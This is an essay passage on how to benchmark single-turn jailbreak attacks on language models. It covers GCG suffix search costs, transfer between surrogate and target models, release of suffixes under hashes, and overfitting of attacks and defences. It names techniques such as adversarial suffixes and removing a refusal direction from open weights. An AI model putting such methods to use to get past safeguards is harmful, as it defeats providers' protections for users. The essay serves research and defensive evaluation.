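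MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* measures a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a system's safety with and without an attack. Each system first answers the plain requests, which gives a baseline score and builds the no-suffix rate into the procedure. A generator then turns every request into several attack prompts, and the same evaluator scores the new replies. But the published results omit the systems' names, so nobody outside MLCommons can repeat a particular result on the same model.

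*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, February 2026) sets out the method for the next versions of MLCommons' benchmark. The method sorts attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model and requires each prompt to fit exactly one category, so that different organizations build comparable test sets. This addresses a problem that the eight standards don't, which is that a benchmark made mostly of famous jailbreaks can reward a model that resists little else.

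The method is less useful for explaining why a suffix fails to transfer. Its categories depend only on visible properties of the prompt, so two suffixes from different surrogates belong in the same category even if one transfers and the other doesn't. Maple and colleagues also limit their scope to attacks that need no access to a model's weights at the time of use. A finished suffix can fall within that scope, but the white-box search that produced it does not.

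### What a full table would cost

The most practical objection to these standards is the computation they require. Ben-Tov and Sharif measured one single-request GCG run at 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOPs and 1 to 2.5 hours on one workstation graphics card. The next calculation applies these figures to a table with five surrogates, ten targets and five seeds per surrogate, assuming 25 search requests for each universal suffix and 100 test requests.

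| | Universal suffixes | One suffix per request |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 5 × 5 = 25 | 5 × 5 × 100 = 2,500 |
| Equivalent single-request runs | up to 625 | 2,500 |
| FLOPs | up to 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 7.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Card-hours | about 625 to 1,560 | 2,500 to 6,250 |
| Days on one card | 26 to 65 | 104 to 260 |
| Replies, including baselines | 26,000 | 26,000 |

Testing on the ten targets adds very little compute. If each prompt and reply together have 600 tokens and each target has 12 billion parameters, the 26,000 replies take about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOPs, not much more than a single GCG run. Generating replies uses a graphics card less efficiently than scoring candidates, so the targets' share of time would be larger than their share of FLOPs, but the searches would still take most of the time. Saving compute is therefore not a good reason for a team that already has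 its suffixes to test them on two open targets instead of ten. Extra surrogates and seeds add much more compute, and a team with little compute should cut surrogates before seeds if its claim is about how reliable an attack is.

The larger version needs too much computation for a student with one GPU, but not for academic research in general. Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark consists of 2,520 runs, each with the same limit. Tuning every method equally can add more runs than the table requires. If each method got 100 trials of one full run each, tuning would add 100 runs per method on every surrogate.

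If 25 universal suffixes were published, another team could add a target to the table by collecting 2,500 replies and 100 baseline replies, without running any search. Beyer and colleagues also propose that new sets of requests include a small fixed subset for development, with the full set still required for main claims. They acknowledge that researchers might come to treat the subset as sufficient.

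### When a small study is enough

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small experiments are sometimes appropriate, and they cite a study that used about 50 requests to show convincingly that attacks adapted to each model can reach very high success rates. Small samples can also be enough to compare two attack strings. If one succeeds on 45 of 50 requests and the other on 5, the exact 95% confidence intervals are 78% to 97% and 3% to 22%, so more requests would not change which string works better.

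How much evidence a paper needs depends on its claim. One checked reply is enough to show that a model can fail. An estimate of how often a search succeeds needs several seeds, and a claim that one method is better than another also needs equal compute and tuning for both methods. Requiring all of this evidence from every paper would suppress useful demonstrations, but a paper that reports one successful suffix should not describe the method as reliable.

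Beyer and colleagues also raise the broader objection that machine learning has progressed despite flawed metrics. Image generation, for example, improved quickly while researchers criticized its standard scores. But anyone can look at generated images and see the improvement, whereas researchers have to run a stronger attack to distinguish a defence that works from one that only disrupts a weak attack.

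### Releasing suffixes safely

Publishing suffixes calls for caution because attackers can use them as they are. Ben-Tov and Sharif disclosed their software to the affected providers before releasing it, then published the suffixes from all their runs with the models' replies. They argue that motivated attackers can reconstruct known methods anyway and that a rough copy is enough for them, while defensive research depends on faithful copies. MLCommons, by contrast, withheld the attack prompts for version 0.5 to prevent misuse.

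Ben-Tov and Sharif's argument is strongest for attacks on open models. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusal direction, which works better than most suffixes, so a list of suffixes adds little danger. The argument is weaker for a suffix that works on a current commercial product, because using one takes no skill and the user may have no other easy way to bypass the product's safeguards.

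Researchers could publish the full text and token IDs of suffixes that work only on open models. If a suffix works on a commercial product, they could inform the provider, give vetted researchers access and publish a cryptographic hash of the suffix. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the string, but it doesn't reveal the string. There are about 10<sup>90</sup> possible suffixes of 20 tokens, so nobody could recover an unreadable one by guessing. When the team releases the string later, readers can use the hash to confirm that it is the one in the paper.

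A team can restrict access to the harmful replies, because the judges' scores, human labels and reply lengths are enough to check most of the statistics.

### Attacks and defences tuned to the test

A fixed protocol makes results comparable, but it also gives researchers something to optimize for. Zephyr-7B-R2D2 was trained to resist GCG, and it holds up fairly well against other attacks that try to force the same target responses. It remains vulnerable to PAIR, which depends much less on making the response start with fixed wording. A benchmark that used only attacks that force a target response would have overestimated the model's robustness.

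Attacks can overfit in the same way. A public leaderboard with 15 known requests encourages developers to adjust their settings until their attacks work well on those 15, and Panfilov and colleagues' tuning experiments showed how much of such a gain can disappear on other requests and models. Even without cheating, if 50 teams each submit a slightly different version, the top entry will rank first partly by chance.

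Beyer and colleagues recommend separate requests for training and evaluation, and new hidden test sets at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. New requests may be easier or harder than the old ones, so organizers would have to run a few reference attacks on both sets to keep results comparable. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft from NIST that helps organizations design their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. For attacks, the best arrangement is probably a fixed test that everyone runs plus an open one in which the attacker may adapt to the target, with the two results reported separately.

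### Differences between models and changing products

Better reporting can reveal that suffixes transfer from Llama-2 to Yi much more often than from Yi to Llama-2, but it can't remove that difference, because models vary in how strongly they refuse and in how they respond to the same string. Two careful teams that choose different surrogates may get very different success rates and both be right. A full table of results for each surrogate and target would show that the difference comes from the models. The table can't cover models that don't exist yet, and a suffix's success on ten current targets may not predict much about its success on an eleventh.

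Commercial models can change after they are tested, and documentation can only limit this problem. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organization FAR.AI, compared how much it would cost to jailbreak four leading models under identical conditions. The comparison is fair for that month, but any of the products may have changed since.

Researchers can at least check whether a commercial model changes during their own tests. They could send the same plain requests and repeat a few suffixes at the start and end of the experiment, and run every suffix on an open model with fixed weights. A shift on the commercial model alone would point to a change in the product. To find out what had changed, or to repeat the original test, they would need the provider to keep the old model and its filters running or give outside researchers access to an archived copy.
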